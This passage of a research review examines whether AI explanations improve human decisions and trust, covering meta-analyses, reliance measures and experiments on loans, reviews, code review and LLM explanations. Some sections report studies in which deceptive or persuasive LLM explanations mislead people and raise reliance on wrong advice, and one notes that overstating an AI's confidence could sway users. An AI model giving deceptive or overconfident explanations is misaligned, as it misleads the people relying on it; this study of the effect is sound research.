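A common goal is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the loan example, the officers alone get 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Officers with AI-only support get 79 and those with explanations get 80, so neither group achieves complementary performance. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, the officers' contribution is the number of right answers they keep when the AI is wrong, minus the number of correct AI recommendations they reject. This is 9 − 10 = −1 with AI-only support and 5 − 5 = 0 with explanations.

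The more accurate an AI is, the less a person can improve on its accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a system is right 90% of the time, a person making yes-or-no decisions can't do better than the system if they override 20% or more of its advice, because at most half of those overrides can be corrections. The rest turn right answers into wrong ones.

Complementary performance is a pass-or-fail test, so it doesn't show why a pair fell short. To find out why, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real users with a hypothetical ideal user, who sees the person's answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. In the loan example, this ideal officer could get at most 95 cases right, because neither answer is right in the other five. The baseline is 80, the score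 for always following the AI.

Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal officer would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real officers did. The AI was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements. With AI-only support, the real officers followed it in 21 disagreements, 15 times rightly and 6 times wrongly. An ideal officer limited to 21 would follow the AI only when it was right but would miss four of the 25 cases where it was right, for a score of 91. With the explanation, the real officers followed the AI in 30 disagreements. An ideal officer who had to do the same would follow it in five cases where it was wrong, for a score of 90.

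| | AI-only support | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 95 | 95 |
| Best score at the real rate of following | 91 | 90 |
| Real score | 79 | 80 |
| Reliance loss (following too rarely or too often) | 4 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss (following in the wrong cases) | 12 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the gap between the baseline and the best possible score, here 15 points, to compare experiments. In both groups, most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so telling the officers to trust the AI slightly more or less would recover little of it.

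The officers' judgement of when to follow the AI got slightly worse with the explanation, even though their discrimination loss fell. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because they never choose between cases. People who followed the AI as often as the officers did, but picked the cases at random, would score about 75.3 at the AI-only rate and 77.5 at the rate with the explanation. The officers beat those scores by 3.8 and 2.5 points respectively, so their extra point of accuracy with the explanation came from following a good system more often.

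The figure of 95 is also an upper limit that users may be unable to reach. It assumes that something in each file reveals whether the AI is right, but if some of the AI's errors are random, nobody could spot them. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate, in which the ideal user can learn only from groups of similar cases. Their method assumes that the user picks one of two answers, so it doesn't yet cover a planner who chooses a number in between.

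A reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered decision quality much less than following it in the wrong cases. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by combining their judgments with the AI's. Such an experiment can hardly show complementary performance, whatever explanation it tests.

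Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation gives their ideal user nothing new, because it only reworks the case details and the AI's answer, which that user already has. On this view, explanations help real people by making them notice or understand something they had missed. In a follow-up, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the same researchers looked for such missed information in an experiment on faked videos. A flickering face was the clue that people used worst and the AI used best. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people somewhat, but they still used the clue much less well than the AI did. An explanation that pointed to the flicker might therefore be more useful than one that listed everything the AI considered.

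### Choosing the comparison

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. Participants without AI got 46% right. Those who saw a simulated AI's recommendation got 68%, and those who also saw an explanation got 74%.

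People with the explainable system did 28 points better than people without AI, but 22 of those points came with the recommendation alone, so only the other 6 can be credited to the explanation. To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment has to compare people who get recommendations with explanations to people who get the same recommendations, on the same cases, without them. The comparison with people working without AI is useful to a company deciding whether to buy the system. A company deciding whether it still needs a person in the process should look at the accuracy of the AI alone, which was about 75% in this experiment, roughly the same as that of people who had its recommendations and explanations.

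The groups must also be alike in everything else. Jessica Hullman wrote *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Human Decision Experiments* with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline. In a blog post about the paper, she reports that many experiments on AI advice don't meet this condition. In some, one display contained more useful information than another, or only one group was told after each decision whether the decision was right. If an explanation screen also shows how confident the AI is, for example, any benefit may come from that number rather than the explanation.

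Hullman and colleagues also argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they told them enough to work out the best decision, including how likely each outcome is in general and how the experiment scores mistakes. Of 35 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only six gave participants enough information. In the rest, some apparent overreliance may have been a reasonable guess about a vaguely described task. This weakens claims that people are irrational more than it weakens comparisons between randomly assigned groups, because those groups get the same vague description.

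### Easier tests that give the wrong answer

Real decisions are expensive to study, so researchers often measure substitutes, such as whether users are satisfied with an explanation or can predict the AI's output from it. Buçinca and colleagues tested both substitutes in their food experiments, using two kinds of explanation. One listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of plates it had classified as similar.

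When 183 other participants had to guess the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the photographs. Among those making the real decision, most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people with the lists answered correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 63% for people with the photographs. In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could notice by looking at the photographs of similar plates. A company that chose the explanation most of its users preferred would have picked the one with which they caught fewer errors.

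Buçinca and colleagues think the guessing test fails because it forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a real decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Their think-aloud study, in which 11 people described their reasoning as they decided, fits this account. Most of them preferred the photographs, as people did in the guessing test, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. Guessing the AI's output can still be a fair test of understanding for a data scientist who needs to know how a model behaves. A test for planners or lenders would have to follow the guess with a decision and include some cases where the AI is wrong.

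## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Explanations improve decisions slightly on average, if at all. The largest pooled estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles and gives more weight to the more precise ones. People in these studies classified cases, for example by judging whether a borrower would repay or whether a mushroom was edible. Haag compared how often separate groups of people were right.

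People given an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and better than people given only the predictions by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person, and many of these experiments report roughly 10 percentage points. At that value, predictions and explanations together raise accuracy by about five points, and adding explanations to predictions raises it by about one. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with only predictions about 52 or 53 times in 100.

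A gain of one percentage point could still be worth having, since a bank that decides a million loans a year would get 10,000 more of them right. But Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, and the gains were larger in the studies with a higher risk. Typical problems were failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups and dropping participants afterwards.

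| Risk of bias | Gain over AI-only support |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the pooled estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15), so the gain in the low-risk studies could easily be due to chance. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the 0.28 is also uncertain. The benefit of having an AI looks more reliable than the benefit of having it explained, because the comparison with no support still showed an effect of 0.62 in the low-risk studies.

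The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effect relative to AI-only support was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attributions differs reliably from zero, but the ranges around the other two are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The ranking isn't stable. An earlier version with 14 papers, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), put counterfactuals at 0.17 and feature attributions at 0.06. Haag suspects that the effect depends on whether an explanation suits the task, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

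The first meta-analysis on this subject, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had only nine articles to work with. The estimates have barely moved since:

| | Articles | Gain over no support | Gain over AI-only support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
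| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

More data has narrowed the confidence interval enough to make the small gain statistically significant. The three analyses are not independent, however, because the later ones reuse many of the same experiments. They also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as one, whereas Haag's AI-only groups include some people who saw such a display.

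In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues compared people using explainable AI with people working without any AI. They found a large gain on text (0.72) and none on tables of data (0.01). These AI systems helped more with text, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their explanations, so it isn't evidence that explanations fail in analytics.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

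People using AI can make better decisions than unaided people but worse ones than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore compared combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two was better alone. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the combinations on average did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two by 0.23.

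The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks, always with an AI that was right 73% of the time. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% on bird pictures. On fake hotel reviews it rose from 55% to 69%, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would explain both results.

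Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly on this measure from experiments without them. The same was true of displays of the AI's confidence. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while this analysis compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, systems and participants. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies. They think the average is too pessimistic because few of the experiments told people whether their decisions had been right.

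### Why the early results looked so good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already found the same weakness in the studies that researchers cited in favour of explanations. They listed eight, including Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, and in every one the AI alone would have beaten the people it was helping. Three of the others show the pattern:

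| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

If an AI is right 87% of the time and people on their own do barely better than chance, anything that gets them to copy the AI will raise their accuracy. An explanation would have this effect, and so might a change that adds no information, such as a larger font. We therefore can't tell from higher accuracy in such an experiment whether the explanation helped people judge the AI's advice or merely persuaded them to take it.

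Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that gave people little reason to copy the AI. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept about 100 per group for each task after screening. Participants either judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right, while people in pilot studies got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the law questions. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by simply following the AI.

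One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as "62.7%". The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the researchers usually highlighted words using LIME, and for law questions they showed a short written argument. Comparing explanations with a confidence score is a harder test than comparing them with a recommendation alone, and a fairer one for a company, because most models can easily produce a confidence score.

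People with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, so complementary performance was possible in this setting. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, people who saw the AI's confidence score got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer got 88%. On law questions, people alone got about 58% right, those with the confidence score 69.5%, and those with an explanation 68.5%, according to Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

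### Gains and losses that cancel out

Bansal and colleagues separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. As a result, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

How this nets out depends on the accuracy of the AI. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the cases that the AI gets right, and lowers it by 10 points on those it gets wrong:

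| Accuracy of the AI | Gain when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1.4 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| 84% | +1.7 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| 95% | +1.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

The 2 and the 10 are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any explanation that mostly persuades people to accept the AI's answer. Such an explanation would seem to have no effect on decisions when the AI is like the one Bansal and colleagues used for reviews, and would seem to improve them when the AI is much better, even though it makes people worse at catching mistakes.

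Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think participants learned early to be wary of the AI. One participant tried taking the AI's advice for a few rounds, got two answers wrong and went back to reading every review carefully.

Better-written explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version found the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but their decisions were no more accurate. For the law questions, a researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote an equally polished argument for every wrong option. When the AI recommended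 a wrong answer, people therefore saw a good argument for it, roughly as they would when a fluent language model is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the explanations with the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, participants saw the case for the runner-up answer as well. This made them less likely to agree with the AI on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. In a sample of comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read faster, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

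Later experiments have produced similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants answered at each stage, so some may have kept their previous answer when the explanation appeared. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI mainly when it was wrong.

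A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time. People using an AI's advice were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What an average near zero can hide

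An average effect of 0.09 might mean that explanations do very little everywhere, or that they help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, that range runs from about six points worse to seven points better. A company adding explanations to its own system could learn very little from such a wide forecast.

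The effect seems to vary less in Haag's larger collection. Removing five outliers from the 68 results left the average at 0.10 and eliminated most of the variation between studies that chance would not explain. Removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more consistent, and these five may come from the settings where explanations matter most. Still, most of these experiments are compatible with a small effect of about the same size.

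The task may explain the remaining differences. Alufaisan and colleagues tested the same kind of explanation, a simple rule that accounted for the AI's prediction, in two tasks. Compared with AI support without the rules, accuracy with them was 3 points higher when people guessed incomes and about 4 points lower when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. However, each group had only 50 people, and Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant benefit from the explanations.

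Results differ even between experiments on the same task. In three experiments from Haag's collection, people judged whether a borrower would repay a loan. As Haag summarises them, Bauer and colleagues found that explanations sometimes led people to accept wrong predictions and lowered their performance. Jakubik and colleagues found no significant difference. Goyal and colleagues found that explanations generally helped, but also brought people's decisions closer to the model's biases.

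The quality of explanations is harder to assess, because few studies measured whether their explanations were faithful to the model. Haag lacked the data to include the validity of explanations, users' trust or their knowledge of AI in the analysis. Averaging over faithful and unfaithful explanations might well understate the benefit of the faithful ones. But the handwritten explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment show that an explanation can be clear and convincing without improving decisions.

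These averages exclude forecasting, because Haag included only choices between categories, as did Schemmer and colleagues. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) is closer to a demand planner's work. Participants managed stock with the help of a language model, and the average effect on individuals was mixed. But some used the model's reasoning to adjust its recommendations and did better than both the human-only and the AI-only benchmarks. The "human-only" participants had recommendations from a conventional ordering method but no language model, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the model's reasoning from the value of its advice.

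### From crowd workers to professionals

Much of this evidence comes from people doing short online tasks for a few dollars. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks spent about 13 minutes on 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right. A planner may work with the same stores for years, wait a week to learn how accurate a forecast was, and have more at stake and more knowledge to use in judging the explanation. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work.

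The results still deserve to be taken seriously despite this limitation. Crowd workers are competent readers of beer reviews, so lack of skill can't explain why they accepted the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and AI performed together. Haag's collection also includes two experiments by Gombolay and colleagues on diagnosing neurological disorders, one with members of the public and one with medical participants. Explanations didn't consistently improve accuracy in either.

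Medicine has the most experiments on professionals. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. This gain is larger than the typical one in the meta-analyses, but 20 of the doctors did worse with explanations, 22 did the same and 34 did better. Some of that spread is surely luck. The same doctors worked with both versions, a design Haag excludes because what people learn in one round can carry over to the next. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that AI support had limited impact on the overall performance of clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, although they found it useful.

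The evidence on professionals is more encouraging than the evidence on crowd workers, but part of the difference may come from weaker comparisons. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported better diagnoses. In one of the prominent successes, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI-assisted diagnosis that included explanations. Some of that improvement may come from the AI's predictions, and counting positive studies can't separate their effect from that of the explanations.

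### When the AI is better than its user

The AI in Bansal and colleagues' law task got 65% of the questions right, a score that current language models far exceed. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, more workplaces will resemble the experiments in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made the results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise concludes that, for decisions that can be checked against a right answer, people have repeatedly made the results worse where the AI is already stronger, unless the collaboration was deliberately designed.

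When an AI is right 95 times in 100, a person reviewing its answers can correct at most five mistakes but could wrongly overrule any of the 95 correct answers. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out the formal conditions for people and AI to complement each other and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI also makes people less willing to correct it, so they let through mistakes they could have caught. They also find that people and AI can still do better together if they tend to make different mistakes.

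*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result in theory. As the AI improves, it first becomes good enough to help a person decide, and later good enough that the person should leave the decision to it. The range between those two points narrows as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information, and it disappears when the overlap is large enough.

Better AI will also make experiments on explanations harder to interpret. If explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI's advice, their measured benefit over advice without explanations should grow as the AI becomes more accurate, even if the explanations don't improve. At best, that benefit raises people's accuracy to the AI's own, which a company could get by using the AI alone.

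Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if that person prevents rare but very expensive errors. A lender, for example, might accept a few more poor decisions on small loans to stop one disastrous large one. An explanation for that lender has to help with the disastrous loan, but an experiment that counts every mistake equally would barely show that benefit.

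## Do explanations make people trust AI more, and is the trust deserved?

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it comes with explanations. Atf and Lewis, in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). This means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. On the scale Atf and Lewis use, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak, although their abstract calls this one "moderate".

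The studies' results also vary by much more than chance would explain. Based on Atf and Lewis's estimate of that spread, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so a company that adds explanations might see a clear rise in trust or none at all. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more kindly. Trust can also have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Residents liked seeing the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had built it, rather than a company out for profit.

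An experiment can show whether explanations cause the extra trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people with programming experience review nine proposed changes to real Python code. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. One version of the tool showed only this recommendation, another added a list of comments on the code, and the third also highlighted the relevant lines and explained how each comment followed from them. Every participant used all three versions, each on different changes.

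| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, comments and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Trust differed significantly only between the top and bottom rows, and agreement only between the top two rows. A bug in the random assignment paired certain tasks with certain versions too often, so part of these differences may come from the tasks.

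Participants agreed more strongly that they could count on the system "to be correct all the time" when they saw more explanation, although GPT-4o's recommendations were equally accurate in every version. All nine recommendations matched what the project had decided, so the higher trust was closer to the system's actual accuracy, but the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers would have noticed a mistake. The fullest explanations did give reviewers reasoning they could dispute, as every written response that questioned the AI's reasoning came from that version.

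### More reliance on right and wrong advice

To test whether people trust an AI more when it is right, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether someone in census data had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were correct for about three-quarters of the incomes and two-thirds of the students. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or full of propaganda and logical fallacies.

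In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week earned more than $108,000 a year. Its neutral explanation was that executives often get bonuses and stock options on top of their salary. The persuasive one suggested that she had a high hourly wage, and the propaganda called her short week "a strategic choice". The short week is the most obvious reason to doubt the prediction, and all three explanations gave the reader a way to dismiss that reason.

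None of the styles made people's decisions significantly more or less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction. The increase was borderline significant for persuasive explanations and smaller still for propaganda, which readers may have found hard to believe. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were more selective about when to follow it. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction or read neutral explanations beat the AI's own accuracy, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations or propaganda, though chance could explain that difference. The effect of neutral explanations is concerning because most tools produce neutral text, whereas an analyst could learn to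 spot propaganda.

Explanations can also make people surer of decisions that haven't improved. In the visual puzzle experiment from Cohen and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer made 27 students more accurate, but adding an explanation didn't improve accuracy further. Their confidence, rated on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The rise is small, and part of it may come from repetition, because everyone saw the explanation on their third attempt at the same puzzle.

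Perhaps people would use explanations better if they could ask for the ones they wanted. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea on 306 people. Each person judged ten loan applicants before and after seeing a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the AI's predictions. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals. Others got the same explanations from a chatbot with preset questions, or from a GPT-4 chatbot that they could ask anything.

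| | AI-only support | Dashboard | Preset chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

When the AI disagreed with people who had started with the right answer, they kept their answer 57% of the time with AI-only support, which gave no explanations, and 11% of the time with the GPT-4 chatbot. The GPT-4 group accepted more good advice than the group without explanations, but only the preset chatbot produced a significant gain. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. Another group used a version of the preset chatbot that steered them towards the factors they had considered important, and its results were much the same as the dashboard's.

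The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations, but was worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the factors that most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people who felt they understood the system better also tended to overrely on it more. Most of this would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire. People with the dashboard or a preset chatbot rated the system as easier to understand and predict, but the explanations did not significantly change how reliable people thought it was or how much they said they trusted it.

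Longer explanations can also raise confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate, from a language model's explanation, the chance that its answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the answers more reliable than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

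Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the responses. The shortest contained only an answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", while the longest were typically 64 to 115 words long. People were more confident in the longer responses but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the longest responses and 57% with those that gave no reasons. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge the explanations largely by how well they were written. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, but newer models write at least as fluently. A planner who knows the store should do better than these participants on a sales forecast, though probably not on a question outside their field.

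### Wrong and empty explanations

People sometimes respond to a reason even when it is empty. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked for permission to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the job was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested a similar idea with a nutrition app and found that empty explanations could produce about as much stated trust as real ones.

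Unfaithful explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations that were plausible but didn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some studies found that even incorrect explanations raised trust, while others found that nonsensical or largely incorrect ones could lower it.

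Part of the difference may come from whether people can tell that an explanation is bad. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had people judge news headlines with help from an AI that labelled them true or false. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone. But people found logically invalid explanations less credible and were misled less by them. In a forecasting system, a language model that has to justify a mistaken answer produces a similarly plausible case for something false, even though nobody built the system to deceive its users.

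A bad explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and written explanations. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up the flawed reasoning. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they were using the AI and when they later worked without it. Cabitza and Natali (2024) found a related effect in logic puzzles, which they call the "XAI halo effect", where misleading explanations influenced people although the advice was accurate.

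*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also describes a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts. It cautions that people in such experiments may have changed how much they relied on the AI without misunderstanding anything. A change in reliance fits the architecture results less well, because people still did worse even when they had no AI to rely on.

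This kind of error is hard for an analyst to notice. Suppose the store's forecast of 130 units is right, but the chart shows the holiday as the cause of sales that the promotion produced. The planner has good reason to trust the system after an accurate forecast, and may then order too much for the next holiday. Checking forecasts against sales would not reveal the problem, because the forecasts are fine.

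### When more trust is an improvement

Persuading people to follow an AI helps them if they have been ignoring good advice. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, all the recommendations were correct, but reviewers who saw them without comments rejected a third. When the recommendations came with comments, reviewers rejected about a tenth.

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment was similar. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that its explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. People's decisions still improved because the AI was far better at the task than they were.

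The benefit depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's. If they make their mistakes independently, the AI is right in this share of their disagreements:

$$q = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

Now suppose an explanation persuades someone to follow the AI in ten more disagreements, without helping them choose which ten:

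| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | AI right when they disagree | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 51% | 87% | +7.3 |
| 75% | 65% | 62% | +2.4 |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 65% | 75% | 38% | −2.4 |

The first row uses the accuracies from Lai and Tan's experiment. An explanation that helps people in that row would not help someone as accurate as the AI, and would harm someone more accurate. A company that has kept records can work out which row its staff are in. If they are in the first, it could tell them how accurate the AI is. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people's trust depended more on the model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy they saw for themselves, than on the confidence score for each prediction. It also describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI was presented as more confident than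 it was. Overstating the AI's confidence seems risky, because it stops helping once people trust the AI enough, and they can't tell when that happens.

In one recent experiment, explanations made people rely on AI more when its answers were right. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right.

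| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations raised both columns, whereas pure persuasion would have raised the first and lowered the second. People who read these explanations also scored higher than the AI's 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large and statistically significant. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from adding explanations to a confidence score on the same kind of question. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 wrote better explanations than those in the earlier experiment. Cohen and colleagues reused those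 earlier explanations for their expert group.

The type of task may matter as well. A reader can check an argument about a written passage against the passage itself. With the visual puzzles, people had to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes, and the explanations didn't help them. Cohen and colleagues consider this difference a likely factor, but they can't isolate the cause because the two tasks also used different models. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

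### Confidence scores as a guide to trust

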